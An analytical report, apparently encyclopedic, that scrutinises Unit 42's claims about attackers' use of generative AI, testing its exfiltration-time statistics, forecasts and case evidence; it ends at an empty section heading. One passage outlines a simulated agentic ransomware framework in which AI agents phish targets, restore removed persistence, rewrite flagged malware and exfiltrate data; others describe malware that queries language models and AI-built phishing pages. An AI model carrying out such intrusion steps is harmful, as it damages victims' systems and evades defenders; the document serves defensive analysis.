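# Unit 42's reporting on how attackers use generative AI

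## What Unit 42 is, what it can see, and how its view of AI has changed

Unit 42 is the threat research and incident response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. After a breach, its responders work out what happened, remove the intruder and restore the affected systems. Its researchers analyse malicious software, track the groups that use it and publish their findings. Since 2025 they have often written about generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images or speech on request) and its use by criminals and state-backed hackers.

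In these reports, a threat actor is a person or group that carries out cyberattacks, whether criminal or working for a state. Initial access is the attacker's first foothold in a victim's systems. Attackers often get it by phishing, which means sending a message that tricks the recipient into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Phishing is a form of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information. Exfiltration means copying data out of the victim's systems.

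One case in Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* involved most of these steps. An administrator at a medical technology firm landed on a fake website that attackers had pushed up the search results, and found a malicious copy of an administrative tool. The link then reached a colleague with administrator rights over the firm's network, and the program ran. The attackers then stole data, spread ransomware (software that encrypts files so that their owner cannot open them) and demanded payment. The attack disrupted manufacturing, shipping and order processing for an extended period. Unit 42's account of the case does not mention AI.

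When attackers do use AI, the type affects how much of the work they must do themselves. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that writes prose and code on request. An attacker might ask one for a phishing email or a script and do everything else by hand. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, read the results and choose its next step. An agent can carry out parts of an intrusion without a person operating it.

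Unit 42's main publication is the yearly Global Incident Response Report, which contains statistics, trends and advice drawn from a year or so of client cases. On 30 July 2025 it added a Social Engineering Edition, about attacks that begin by deceiving people. Of the incidents Unit 42 had handled over the previous year, 36% started that way. Unit 42 also publishes opinion articles, case reports on single intrusions or groups, and threat briefs, short notices about a vulnerability or campaign that defenders need to act on quickly. Case reports about attackers' use of AI became frequent in autumn 2026, with two published on consecutive days in early September and three more by 12 November.

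### Where its information comes from

Most of the statistics come from Unit 42's caseload, the incidents that clients hired it to handle in a given period. The *Global Incident Response Report 2025* (2025) covers more than 500 cases, and the number has grown since.

| Publication | Cases | Period | Countries | Where victims had their headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, 2025 report | over 500 | October 2023 to December 2024 | 38 | about 80% in the US |
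| Unit 42, Social Engineering Edition | over 700 | May 2024 to May 2025 | 49 | about 73% in North America |
| Unit 42, 2026 report | over 750 | October 2024 to September 2025 | over 50 | about 65% in the US |

The three samples are not separate, because about eight months of cases fall within both the Social Engineering Edition and the 2026 report.

Clients range from fewer than 50 staff to more than 100,000, but Unit 42 noted a trend toward larger clients with more mature security. Sam Rubin, the senior vice president who runs its consulting and threat intelligence work, wrote in the 2025 report that in every case the situation had escalated until the client's own security team called for backup. The figures therefore leave out attacks that a mail filter stopped, that a company's own staff dealt with, or that nobody noticed. The caseload is good evidence about serious breaches at large,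 mostly American organisations, but it can't reliably show how common AI is in cyberattacks generally.

Clients' concerns also affect the numbers. Cases tied to North Korean operatives posing as remote IT workers tripled in 2024, and Unit 42 acknowledged that greater awareness may have led more clients to look for them. Unit 42 also offered help to customers exposed to two 2024 vulnerabilities in Palo Alto Networks' own firewall software. In preparing the 2026 report, it had to correct some figures because so many cases involved those vulnerabilities. It also deliberately emphasised cases that reveal emerging trends, which for some topics meant working from a small part of the dataset. Both yearly reports listed AI among the trends, and the AI cases in them are examples Unit 42 picked rather than a representative sample.

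As well as its cases, Unit 42 uses telemetry, the technical data that Palo Alto Networks' products send back from customers' networks. Telemetry covers many more organisations than the cases do, but only those that bought the products, and its records of files and connections aren't labelled to show which were the work of an AI. Unit 42 also watches leak sites, the dark-web pages where extortion groups name their alleged victims and can claim whatever they choose.

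Unit 42's case report of 3 September 2026, about attacks on Latin American organisations, began with basic security errors that exposed the attackers' use of AI tools. Such evidence shows most directly how attackers work, but it comes from careless attackers. In other cases the evidence is the attacker's own statement. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes an intrusion that took less than ten hours. The attacker said during negotiations that they had used frontier models, the most capable kind.

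Unit 42 also runs its own tests. For the 2025 report, its researchers simulated a ransomware attack using generative AI at each stage, and Unit 42 labelled the results "lab-based". In 2026 Palo Alto Networks also tested frontier models through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company's testers found as many vulnerabilities in a few months as would normally take a year. These tests show what a skilled team can do with the tools, but not whether criminals are doing it.

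The largest gap, which Unit 42 acknowledged in the 2026 report, is that much of attackers' AI use happens on their own infrastructure, "beyond our ability to directly observe". An attacker who has a model write malware or sort through stolen files does so on machines that no client owns. Real use of AI could therefore be far higher than the cases suggest. But any general claim about how attackers work has to rely on inference from finished products, such as the wording of a message or the layout of a script, and a fluent email does not prove that a machine wrote it.

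### What the company sells

Palo Alto Networks sells defences against the threat that Unit 42 describes. Unit 42 itself sells incident response, penetration tests, AI security assessments and a retainer, which is a standing contract for its help. In the 2026 report, Unit 42 advised readers to take out an incident response retainer, move network and cloud security onto a single platform, and adopt a secure browser built for business use. Palo Alto Networks offers all three. The Social Engineering Edition has a section near the end headed "How Palo Alto Networks Can Help", which is mostly a list of product names.

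That does not make the figures wrong, but it matters more because outsiders cannot recompute them. Unit 42 publishes percentages, medians and short case summaries, but not the case records. A vendor also gains from both of Unit 42's usual claims, that attacks are getting faster and that known defences still work. In its 2026 report, Unit 42 found that preventable gaps had contributed to more than 90% of incidents.

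The selling is plainest in the promotional copy for the 2026 report, which makes stronger claims about AI than the report does. Unit 42 cautioned in the report that AI "is not an attacker 'easy button'", but its home page advertised the report with the line that AI gets attackers from initial access to exfiltration in minutes, "effortlessly bypassing traditional defenses". Palo Alto Networks' press release, *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026), credits attackers' use of AI with a fourfold gain in speed over the year, and its opening paragraph doesn't limit the claim to any group of attacks. In the report, the fourfold gain applies to the fastest quarter of intrusions, which reached exfiltration within 72 minutes.

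### From "early observations" to a "generational shift"

Unit 42's first advice on AI was fairly reassuring. In a summary of Unit 42's October 2024 report on emerging AI risks, Palo Alto Networks said that established measures such as network segmentation and identity protection remained effective even against novel threats.

In February 2025 Unit 42 wrote of "early observations" of AI-assisted attacks and judged attackers' use of generative AI "more evolutionary than revolutionary at this point". In the same sentence it claimed that the technology was already transforming attack capabilities. The two judgements are hard to reconcile, and Unit 42 gave thin support for the second: a description of what language models can do for an attacker, a market in deepfake tools, and its own simulation. Five months later, in the Social Engineering Edition, Unit 42 described some attackers as "now experimenting"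 with AI, called adoption "uneven" and found that conventional techniques still dominated. It had seen only limited use of agents.

In its yearly report of 17 February 2026, Unit 42 made the much firmer claim that threat actors had "moved from experimentation to routine operational use" during 2025. Yet in the same report it called attackers "still early in their adoption of AI-enabled tradecraft" and described the evidence of large-scale adoption by state-backed groups as limited. These statements are compatible if "routine" means that many attackers now use a language model for small jobs, such as drafting an extortion message or fixing a script, and "early" means that few have rebuilt their operations around one. Unit 42 defined neither word and didn't count the cases in which it had found AI. The change from "experimenting" also seems larger than the new evidence supports, since the 2026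 report's caseload ended only four months after the Social Engineering Edition's. Research outside the caseload may account for some of the difference.

That spring the company gained access to stronger models and began to issue forecasts. In April, Anthropic gave selected companies its Mythos model so that they could find and fix security flaws. Unit 42 estimated at the time that attackers would have the same capabilities within a year, according to CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*. In May, the company warned that attackers would begin exploiting vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed in three to five months, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Palo Alto Networks was also promoting *Unit 42 Breaking Insights*, a briefing by Rubin and the company's chief information security officer, with the claim that the threat landscape had "hit an inflection point".

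Unit 42 published a less alarmed assessment in July 2026. For *AI, Automation and Attacks*, an opinion article, an intern, Ria Bhatia, interviewed two Unit 42 managers and paraphrased their views. Andy Piazza, senior director of threat intelligence, thought that demand for stories about AI's impact made AI-enabled campaigns seem more prominent in the media than they were in practice. Unit 42 had not observed "a meaningful shift in capabilities". Attackers were testing AI on techniques they already used, and their campaigns had so far had no major impact. Part of Piazza's reasoning was that the way to break into a system depends on how that system works, whatever tools the intruder uses. He expected the assessment to change as more attackers adopted AI.

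Richard Emerson, senior manager of reactive intelligence, agreed that AI had brought no fundamentally different attack vectors, but he put more emphasis on its growing sophistication and scale. He cited ransomware in which an AI agent managed several stages of an extortion operation, though not with full autonomy. He also pointed to thieves who steal credentials for cloud AI services and can leave the victim with millions of dollars in charges.

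On 26 August 2026 Rubin told reporters in New York that the company saw "a generational shift in cybersecurity", and that the early waves of the threat that was forecast in April had arrived. CyberScoop reported him as saying that defences built up over years were not ready for attacks at machine speed. Sherrod DeGrippo, Unit 42's vice president of threat intelligence, said that AI had "seeped into every part of what threat actors do". She was more guarded about autonomy, saying that fully agentic attacks were not far off, "but right now it's piece by piece by piece".

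Much of the difference between "early observations" and "generational shift" comes from the eighteen months between them, when both the models and attackers' use of them advanced. Emerson and DeGrippo barely differ, since both described AI taking over parts of an attack, with full autonomy still to come.

Piazza's account conflicts with the February 2026 report. Unit 42 wrote there that the experimental phase had ended during 2025, but five months later Piazza, its senior director of threat intelligence, described attackers who test and explore. Unit 42's February claim that AI was opening "entirely new attack vectors" is mostly compatible with what Piazza and Emerson said, although both seem to deny it. Unit 42's main examples were intruders who turn a company's own AI systems against it, while Piazza and Emerson were talking about how attackers break into systems in general.

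Piazza thought defenders could handle AI-driven threats with existing processes and controls, but Rubin called organisations "ill-equipped" to detect and respond to them. Rubin could cite a new case, the ten-hour intrusion, which Unit 42 was still investigating in August. New evidence cannot fully explain the disagreement, though, because the company was already talking of an inflection point in the spring. Piazza was assessing the attacks Unit 42 had seen, while Rubin was also discussing what its testers had done with models still closed to the public. Piazza had come close to Rubin's view in July, when he warned that organisations that rely mainly on detecting and responding to intrusions might struggle to keep up if AI made attackers faster.

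## Attack times in the caseload and in a simulated attack

Unit 42's main statistical evidence that attackers are getting faster is the time to exfiltration, measured from initial compromise to confirmed data theft. In its 2026 report, Unit 42 found that the fastest quarter of intrusions reached exfiltration within 72 minutes in 2025, compared with 285 minutes in 2024. This is the fourfold gain in speed that the company advertises. The 72 minutes is a first quartile, so about three quarters of cases took longer.

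Other figures in the same report changed much less. The share of cases in which the theft took under an hour rose from 19% to 22%. The median time was two days in 2025, and Unit 42 had also reported about two days for 2024.

### What "four times faster" amounts to

Based on the published figures, the fourfold change corresponds to at most about six more cases in every hundred taking under 72 minutes. In 2024, 19% of cases took under an hour and 25% took under 285 minutes, so between 19% and 25% took under 72 minutes. In 2025, 25% did. The increase was probably close to six points, because 72 minutes is only a little more than an hour. If the 2024 cases between 60 and 285 minutes were evenly spaced, about 19.3% took under 72 minutes, and the rise was 5.7 points.

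The quartile moved so far because few cases lay near it. In 2024, only six in every hundred attacks took between 60 and 285 minutes. If three slow attacks in every hundred had instead taken under an hour, the 25th fastest would have been the one previously ranked 22nd, which took somewhere in that range. The quartile could therefore have dropped by hours even if the other 97 attacks were no faster.

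This arithmetic assumes that the cases in the two years are comparable and that Unit 42 calculated all the figures from the same set of cases. Rounding could move the result by about half a point. The periods are also slightly unclear, because Unit 42 compares calendar years even though the caseload for the 2026 report ends in September 2025.

A bigger problem is that Unit 42 doesn't give the number of cases with a known theft time. Only cases with confirmed theft can have one, and even among extortion cases in 2025, just 57% involved data theft. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the margin of error, but they can work out a best case, in which all of the roughly 500 cases in the 2025 report and 750 in the 2026 report had a known time. Even then, if nothing had changed, a gap as large as the one between 19% and 22% would turn up by chance about one time in five. The larger gap at the 72-minute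 line would turn up about one time in fifty, or one time in ten if only 300 cases a year had a known time. The quickest attacks probably did get somewhat faster, but it's uncertain by how much.

### When the times fell

Older reports help to show whether the timing fits AI as the cause.

| Year | Median time to exfiltration | First quartile | Share under an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | nine days | under 15 hours | – |
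| 2023 | two days | – | – |
| 2024 | about two days | 285 minutes | 19% |
| 2025 | two days | 72 minutes | 22% |

The median attack time had fallen from nine days to two by 2023, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Incident Response Report 2024* (2024). It stayed at about two days through 2024 and 2025, while language models improved and their use spread. Rounding to the day could obscure a change of several hours, but not another fall as steep as the earlier one.

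ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so the dates alone don't rule out some effect from AI in 2023. But according to Palo Alto Networks' *Today's Attack Trends* (2024), the median time in cases that didn't involve extortion was already under one day in 2022, and almost all of that year came before ChatGPT's release.

The 2024 report also gives explanations for faster data theft that don't involve AI. Attackers were increasingly taking whatever data they found and sorting it later, which Unit 42 linked to earlier exfiltration. In a huge 2023 campaign, the criminal group CL0P exploited MOVEit, a file-transfer program. The data it wanted was on the internet-facing servers it had broken into, so the theft was fairly easy to automate. In a July 2024 update to the report, Palo Alto Networks judged that AI had so far changed the threat landscape incrementally rather than dramatically.

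Less than a year later, the company described the change differently. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (2025), a May blog post, presents the median's fall from nine days to two as an alarming shift "following the introduction of AI technologies", and incorrectly calls the median a mean. In its July 2026 opinion article, Unit 42 wrote that AI's efficiencies had turned "what once took days into a matter of hours", although the typical intrusion in its own caseload still took two days.

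The argument that AI has sped up attacks has to rest on the quickest ones. The first quartile of attack times fell to a third of its 2021 value by 2024, then to a quarter of its 2024 value by 2025, while attackers were adopting AI.

### The 25-minute simulation

Unit 42 also timed an attack that it knew had used AI throughout, the ransomware attack that its researchers simulated for the 2025 report. They got from initial compromise to exfiltration in 25 minutes. The May 2025 post describes a framework in which a separate AI agent handles each stage:

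- **Reconnaissance:** The agent collects public information about the target and keeps watching for changes. In the company's example, it infers from job adverts that a firm uses SAP business software, finds an SAP test server and matches it to a known vulnerability.
- **Initial access:** It writes phishing messages for individual people and switches channel when one fails. A finance chief who ignores an email gets a more casual message in a fake Microsoft Teams chat.
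- **Execution:** Before it runs malicious code, it checks who the user is and which security tools are active.
- **Persistence:** It sets up several ways to keep its access, and restores any that defenders remove.
- **Defence evasion:** When security software flags the malware, the agent rewrites the code or disguises its network traffic.
- **Discovery:** It maps the internal network and picks out valuable data.
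- **Exfiltration:** It sends the data out in small pieces through an ordinary service such as Slack, and changes to another service if someone blocks the transfer.

These examples show how such agents could work and are not a record of the test. Palo Alto Networks credited "this kind of automation" with the 25-minute result, but the post doesn't specify which models the team used, how often it ran the attack, how much people intervened or whether anyone was defending the network.

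The company's claim of a "100x" increase in speed comes from dividing the two-day median (2,880 minutes) by the simulated time (25 minutes), which gives about 115. But a staged attack and a median of real cases differ in much more than the use of AI. Real intruders sleep, wait for a buyer for their access, and find their way around networks they have never seen. Some have no reason to hurry. Unit 42's researchers were working in a test environment and trying to measure speed. For a fair comparison, the same team would have to attack the same network without AI, and Unit 42 published no such test.

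The multiple also depends heavily on which real attacks serve as the baseline. The simulation was about 11 times as fast as the first quartile for 2024, but little more than twice as fast as a one-hour theft, and 19% of that year's cases took less than an hour. People can move quickly by deception alone. In a case from the 2025 report, the criminal group Muddled Libra tricked a service provider's helpdesk and took over an account with high privileges across the network within 40 minutes, and Unit 42 doesn't attribute any of that speed to AI.

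The simulation still shows that a skilled team with the tools of early 2025 could get from first foothold to stolen data in under half an hour in at least one test environment. In the 2026 report, Unit 42 went further and wrote that its real cases reflected "this acceleration". The real attacks did get faster, which is consistent with the test, but the test can't show why.

### Whether AI explains the change

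Unit 42 has not published a comparison of attack times between intrusions that used AI and those that didn't, which would be the most direct check on whether AI speeds up attacks. The comparison would be hard to make because much of attackers' AI use is not visible to Unit 42. It bases its case that AI speeds up attacks on what the tools can do and on traces of them in individual intrusions.

Dan O'Day, a senior consulting director at Unit 42, explained the reasoning on the Unspoken Security podcast, in the episode *Stolen Credentials, Fake Hires, and the New Insider Threat*. He said that more than one in five incidents reached exfiltration in the first hour, and that "we certainly think AI is a huge driver of that". The signs were sometimes clear, he said, such as emojis and well-commented code in an attack, but other evidence was "more speculative", such as criminals discussing prompting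 tricks in underground forums. The host, AJ Nash, had been less careful earlier in the episode, saying of the drop to 72 minutes that AI "is what is causing that".

Many of the uses of AI that Unit 42 lists fall outside the period it timed. Reconnaissance, phishing and scanning for vulnerable systems mostly happen before the initial compromise, and ransom negotiation happens after the data is stolen. AI could speed up all of these, and let attackers take on more victims, without shortening the time to exfiltration.

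Some uses of AI fall between break-in and theft. In one ransomware investigation, Unit 42 recovered scripts that helped the attackers move between machines and weaken security controls across hundreds of systems, and it judged parts of them consistent with AI-assisted development. An intruder with a stolen login can also ask a company's own AI assistant for network maps or administrators' guides. So AI may well have saved some attackers time at this stage, but nobody has measured how much.

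Several other changes could have had the same effect, including the use of stolen logins, which Unit 42 itself credits with helping intruders move faster. Identity-based techniques, such as phishing and the use of stolen passwords, accounted for 65% of initial access in the 2026 report, but that figure alone doesn't show a change from the year before. The share of cases in which data from online business applications was relevant did rise, from 6% in 2022 to 18% in 2024 and 23% in 2025. Attackers who hold a valid access token for such an application can sometimes download its data without crossing the company's network. In one case, attackers used tokens from a sales tool, Salesloft Drift, to reach customer records held in Salesforce. The five-point rise from 2024 to 2025 is about as large as the shift at the 72-minute line, but Unit 42 doesn't show that the same cases account for both.

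Theft without encryption is a weaker explanation. Encryption appeared in 78% of extortion cases in 2025, down from 92% in 2024, and a company blog post, Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), describes skipping it as faster and quieter for the attacker. But attackers who encrypt files usually steal the data first, so skipping encryption shortens the whole attack more than the time to theft. It may still shorten the time to theft indirectly, if attackers who only want data go straight for it. Unit 42 suggested a similar explanation in 2024 for why cases without extortion were so quick.

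Criminals have also changed how they divide the work. Initial access brokers break into networks and pass the access to other criminals. Mandiant, another large incident response firm, found that the median time between a broker's entry and the start of a ransomware operator's work fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds, according to FIR Risk's *INTEL-9* (2026). FIR Risk attributes the drop to brokers delivering malware directly for the ransomware operators instead of advertising access on forums, and doesn't credit AI.

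Mandiant's figure and Unit 42's measure different periods, so neither can be used to confirm the other. But if Unit 42 measures from the broker's break-in, a quicker handover would produce much the same pattern as its data. Removing a wait of a few hours would make little difference to a two-day intrusion, but it could cut a five-hour intrusion to one hour.

Better detection can lower the figures even if no attacker speeds up. The median number of days an intruder spent in a network before the victim noticed fell from 26.5 in 2021 to 13 in 2023 and 7 in 2024. When defenders remove a slow intruder before any theft, there is no exfiltration time to record, so quick thefts make up more of the remaining cases. Unit 42 thought some clients were asking for its help earlier, which can stop attackers before they reach their goals. This effect should lower the median too, so it fits the fall between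 2021 and 2023 better than the change in 2025.

The 2026 report also covers more cases, with a smaller share of American victims. Unit 42 doesn't say whether the attack times were among the figures it corrected for the two firewall vulnerabilities. Since the fourfold change depends on about six cases in a hundred, even a modest change in the kinds of incident could account for much of it.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and none rules out AI. Brokers and data thieves can use language models too. But the caseload figures would look much the same whether AI had contributed a lot or very little.

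### The 15-minute and 39-second figures

Two shorter times often appear next to the 72 minutes. One is from the 2026 report, where Unit 42 wrote, under the heading of AI and faster exploitation, that attackers start scanning for a new vulnerability within 15 minutes of its announcement. Scanning means probing computers across the internet for the flaw.

The claim is much older than the report. It appears in Unit 42's *Attackers Move Quickly to Exploit High-Profile Zero Days*, a post about its 2022 report, which cites a 2021 company study. That study (Palo Alto Networks, 2021) covered January to March 2021 and found that most scans began 15 to 60 minutes after an announcement. In one case, involving Microsoft Exchange email servers, they began within five minutes. Attackers were therefore already reaching the 15-minute mark more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, so the figure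 can't be evidence that AI has made them faster.

The 39-second figure is newer, but its origin is unclear. It appeared in April 2026 in the title of a company podcast episode, Threat Vector's *39 Seconds to Breach* (2026), with Wendi Whitmore, the company's chief security intelligence officer. Palo Alto Networks' *39 Seconds* (2026), a blog post published the following month, gave it as the time from initial access to data exfiltration and attributed it to "Unit 42 research". The post doesn't name a case or a dataset, or explain whether 39 seconds is a record, an average or a test result. A single theft that quick is believable, for example where a script with a stolen token copies files from cloud storage, but we could learn little from it about attacks in general.

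The same post describes the fourfold change as a "400-times year-over-year increase in exfiltration speed". Most likely, someone confused 400 times with 400%. At 400 times the speed, the 2024 time of 285 minutes would have fallen to 43 seconds.

### How the fastest quarter became all attacks

The press release that opened with an unqualified claim of a fourfold gain in speed later gave 72 minutes as the time "in the fastest attacks". The company's blog post of the same day had "Attacks Now 4x Faster" in its title and referred in the text to "the fastest cases we investigated". Even this more careful wording is slightly inaccurate, because 72 minutes is the upper limit for the fastest quarter of cases. The fastest attacks took well under 72 minutes, since 22% of cases were over within an hour.

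Other publications stated the claim even less precisely. Salivio's (2026) news story, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks now steal data in 72 minutes*, limited the figure to "the fastest intrusions" in its first sentence but not in its headline. The software company Kiteworks wrote that threat groups in general were working four times faster than a year before. The introduction to O'Day's podcast interview described 72 minutes as the time from access to "full impact", although Unit 42 had timed only the theft of data. O'Day himself distinguished the fastest quarter from "all incidents".

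*Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*, a release for the Asia-Pacific region published by KBI.Media, accurately gives 72 minutes as the time for "the fastest 25% of intrusions" and compares it with 285 minutes the year before.

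## Traces of AI in phishing, false identities and extortion

The caseload figures can't show whether AI made attacks faster, so much of Unit 42's argument depends on traces of AI in particular attacks. Its 2026 report gives eight examples, and the evidence behind them varies widely.

| Example | What the attacker used AI for | Grounds given in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Insider at a client company | Researching systems, writing a script, fixing errors | Forensic analysis |
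| Suspected North Korean job applicants | Altering images for false identities | Accounts using AI image services |
| Fake company used for recruitment | Inventing members of staff | None |
| Ransomware scripts | Writing code | Style of the code |
| Ransom negotiation | Writing messages | Tone and timing |
| Shai-Hulud campaign | Writing code | None |
| Intoxicated extortionist | Writing threats and planning the extortion | None |
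| LAMEHUG malware | Generating commands | Ukrainian government advisory |

### Cases with direct evidence

The evidence is strongest for the insider. According to Unit 42, forensic analysis showed that this person had prepared an attack on the company with its own AI assistant, using it to research internal systems, write a denial-of-service script (which overloads a system until it stops responding) and fix errors. A company's own assistant can keep records of what each user asked, so investigators don't have to infer the use of AI from the finished script. Most attackers can use their own chatbot, which leaves the victim without such records.

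It's less certain how much the assistant helped. Unit 42 thought the insider probably couldn't have operated as effectively against core infrastructure without it, but forensic records can't show what the person could have done alone.

In research on a campaign called Wagemole, Unit 42 found suspected North Korean accounts using AI image services to create fake job applicants. The evidence of AI use is fairly direct, but the link to North Korea is only suspected. Unit 42 doesn't say whether any of these applicants got a job.

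In a related operation, attackers invented a company and gave it a presence on several social networks. They combined AI-generated identities with repurposed accounts and altered profiles of real professionals. Repurposing accounts and altering profiles don't require AI, and Unit 42 doesn't explain how it recognised the generated identities.

Unit 42's account of LAMEHUG relies on an investigation by CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team. In July 2025 CERT-UA reported that this suspected Russian malware got its instructions from a language model over the internet. Malware of this kind normally waits for commands from a human operator. Unit 42 links LAMEHUG to Fighting Ursa, its name for the Russian state-backed group also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear.

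This is strong evidence of AI use, because a program that queries a model must contain the means to do so, which analysts can find in its code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar program, HONESTCUE, which prompts Google's Gemini model to write part of its code while it runs. Google thought HONESTCUE was probably still a proof of concept. Neither program is evidence of how often attackers use such malware, or whether it makes them faster.

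### Cases inferred from style

Unit 42 suspected that the attackers used AI in writing the ransomware scripts because the scripts had unusually thorough comments (notes in the code that explain what it does), several variants built from a template, and fallback logic, which tries another method when the first one fails.

Careful programmers do all of these things too. A script could also have a language model's style even if the attacker had only downloaded it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of underground forums, found that most cybercrime relies on scripts and other material that somebody has already made.

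How strongly a stylistic sign points to AI depends on how common it is in human work and on how many attackers use AI. Suppose that 80% of AI-written attack scripts have unusually thorough comments, and so do 20% of the others. (These numbers are invented, since Unit 42 published no such rates.) If AI wrote a tenth of all attack scripts, it wrote only about 31% of the thoroughly commented ones, but if it wrote half of all scripts, it wrote 80% of them. An investigator therefore needs a rough idea of how widely attackers use AI to judge one script, and the cases were supposed to supply that idea.

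A sign that people rarely leave is much better evidence of AI use. If only 1% of human-written scripts had it, the 31% in the example would rise to 90%. Emojis in code may fit this description better than comments do. But an attacker can delete either, so Unit 42 could be missing scripts that a model wrote, as well as wrongly flagging scripts that people wrote.

Unit 42 also pointed to the scripts' "machine-like execution" across hundreds of systems. But any script runs at machine speed, whether a person or an AI wrote it. If AI saved these attackers time, it was probably in writing and testing the code.

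The extortion messages are weaker evidence of AI use. Unit 42's negotiators noticed that one attacker's replies were unusually consistent in tone, grammar, rhythm and turnaround time. Unit 42 judged that this fit "templated or AI-assisted messaging", but a template can be text a person wrote earlier. The same report describes ransomware groups with defined roles, repeatable negotiation playbooks and a reputation to protect. A group like that could send steady, well-written replies without AI.

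Shai-Hulud was a 2025 campaign that spread malicious code through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Unit 42 "assessed" that the attackers had used a language model to generate malicious scripts, but gave no reasons in the 2026 report. If it relied on signs like the emojis and well-commented code that Dan O'Day mentioned on the podcast, the same doubts apply to this assessment.

In the eighth case, an unskilled attacker stole sensitive data but had no plan for demanding money. According to Unit 42, the attacker had a language model write an extortion strategy with deadlines and pressure tactics, then recorded a threat video in bed, visibly drunk, reading the script word for word from a screen. Unit 42's researchers called the technique "vibe extortion", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Low-Skilled Cybercriminals Use AI to Perform "Vibe Extortion" Attacks*.

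The video is good evidence that the attacker was reading a prepared text, but Unit 42 doesn't explain how it knew that a model had written it. The attacker may have admitted it, or the screen may have been visible. Unit 42 may have inferred it from the contrast between the polished script and its reader, but a script written by an accomplice or copied from another ransom note could show the same contrast.

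### Phishing and impersonation

Unit 42's Social Engineering Edition covers attacks for which generative AI seems especially well suited, since deceiving people takes convincing text and speech. Of all cases, 36% began with social engineering, and phishing accounted for 65% of those, but Unit 42 didn't count how many involved AI.

Unit 42 described three layers of "AI-enabled tooling". The first is automation, which follows fixed rules to send phishing messages or test stolen passwords. Unit 42 acknowledged that these capabilities aren't new, and they don't need AI.

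The second layer is generative AI, which attackers in multiple investigations used to write highly personalised messages based on public information about the target. Some campaigns used cloned voices of executives in phone scams, and in longer intrusions attackers used AI to draft replies during conversations. If Unit 42 is right about these cases, AI did work that previously needed a person. But Unit 42 doesn't explain how it recognised the AI-written messages.

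The third layer is agents. Unit 42 called their adoption limited, but had seen attackers use them to link reconnaissance on several platforms with sending messages. It also included a case of false job applicants with fake CVs and social media profiles in this layer, but did not explain which steps an agent had carried out.

In the three intrusions that Unit 42 described in most detail, a caller tricked a helpdesk, and Unit 42 doesn't mention AI in any of them. In one, the caller posed as a locked-out employee, got the login protections reset and stole more than 350 GB of data. Another attacker called repeatedly over several days, learning the helpdesk's procedures and improving the story each time. The third failed at several phishing attempts, then phoned IT support posing as a travelling executive. This worked until an automatic check blocked the unfamiliar device and location.

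Attackers used voice or callback techniques in 23% of the social engineering cases. Unit 42 doesn't say how many of the voices were cloned, so the figure isn't a measure of AI fraud.

### Whether AI makes phishing more successful

In the 2026 report, Unit 42 wrote that phishing campaigns were achieving "higher conversion rates" because AI helped attackers write credible, error-free messages. A conversion rate is the share of targets who fall for a message. Unit 42 did not publish conversion rates for AI-written or other phishing messages.

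Unit 42 reported that 23% of its cases began with phishing in 2024 and 22% in 2025. The Social Engineering Edition, which overlaps both periods, also reported 23%. These figures show no sign of a rise, but they can't disprove the claim, because a success rate also requires a count of the messages that failed, and the caseload leaves those out.

Phishing's share of initial access could stay flat even if AI made phishing more effective. If each delivered message became twice as likely to work, but better filters stopped half of the messages that used to get through, the number of break-ins would stay the same. If attackers also got better at exploiting software vulnerabilities, both routes could produce more break-ins while their shares stayed the same. Vulnerabilities also accounted for 22% of initial access in 2025, and Unit 42 thought automation was helping attackers there too.

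At the largest companies, phishing accounted for 17% of initial access in 2025, compared with 26% for vulnerabilities. Unit 42 suggested that stronger email filtering and staff awareness might partly explain phishing's lower share. The number of phishing cases probably rose, from roughly 115 in the 2025 report to 165 in the 2026 report, but only because the total caseload grew by about half.

A company that filters email can judge this better because it also sees messages that never lead to a breach. The email security company Proofpoint wrote in August 2025, near the end of the period covered by the 2026 report, that emails and scripts generated by language models had "so far had little impact". It was more concerned about AI tools that build websites.

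### Phishing pages from AI website builders

AI website builders make a site from a short description. Attackers can use them to create a page that imitates a company or offers a fake prize and then sends visitors to another site that steals their passwords.

In August 2025 Unit 42 published a breakdown, based on telemetry, of the AI services that attackers had misused for phishing. Website builders made up about 40% of the misuse it found, writing assistants about 30% and chatbots almost 11%. Unit 42 gave no total, and the figures don't show what share of all phishing used AI.

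The 30% for writing assistants is especially easy to misread as a measure of AI use. In the cases Unit 42 examined, attackers had used those platforms to host simple pages with a message such as a notice about new documents. The pages showed "no clear signs of AI involvement". An attacker can benefit from a platform's trusted web address without using its AI.

The evidence that attackers use AI website builders is stronger. Unit 42 found two phishing pages from May 2025 that attackers had made with a popular AI builder, one offering a free coupon and the other gift cards. To see how easy this was, its researchers used a builder to make a fake Palo Alto Networks site, which they didn't publish. The service needed only a working email address and a brief description of the company, and produced a plausible draft in about five to ten seconds.

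These tools can save time on one task, but Unit 42 found the real attacks "relatively rudimentary" and thought they might not fool most people. It expected the attacks to improve as their builders did.

Other companies saw the same kind of misuse of other services. De la Hoz (2025), in *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites*, reported that attackers were using v0, Vercel's AI site builder. Proofpoint found growing misuse of another builder, Lovable, for phishing, malware and fraud.

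A builder can also leave traces that are more reliable than style. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitates a cryptocurrency exchange, and found software components and image links specific to Lovable. It also noted the kit's complexity and wordy log messages, which would be weak evidence on their own. The Lovable traces make the finding much stronger because a person writing the kit by hand would have little reason to include them.

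### Whether AI lowers the skill needed for crime

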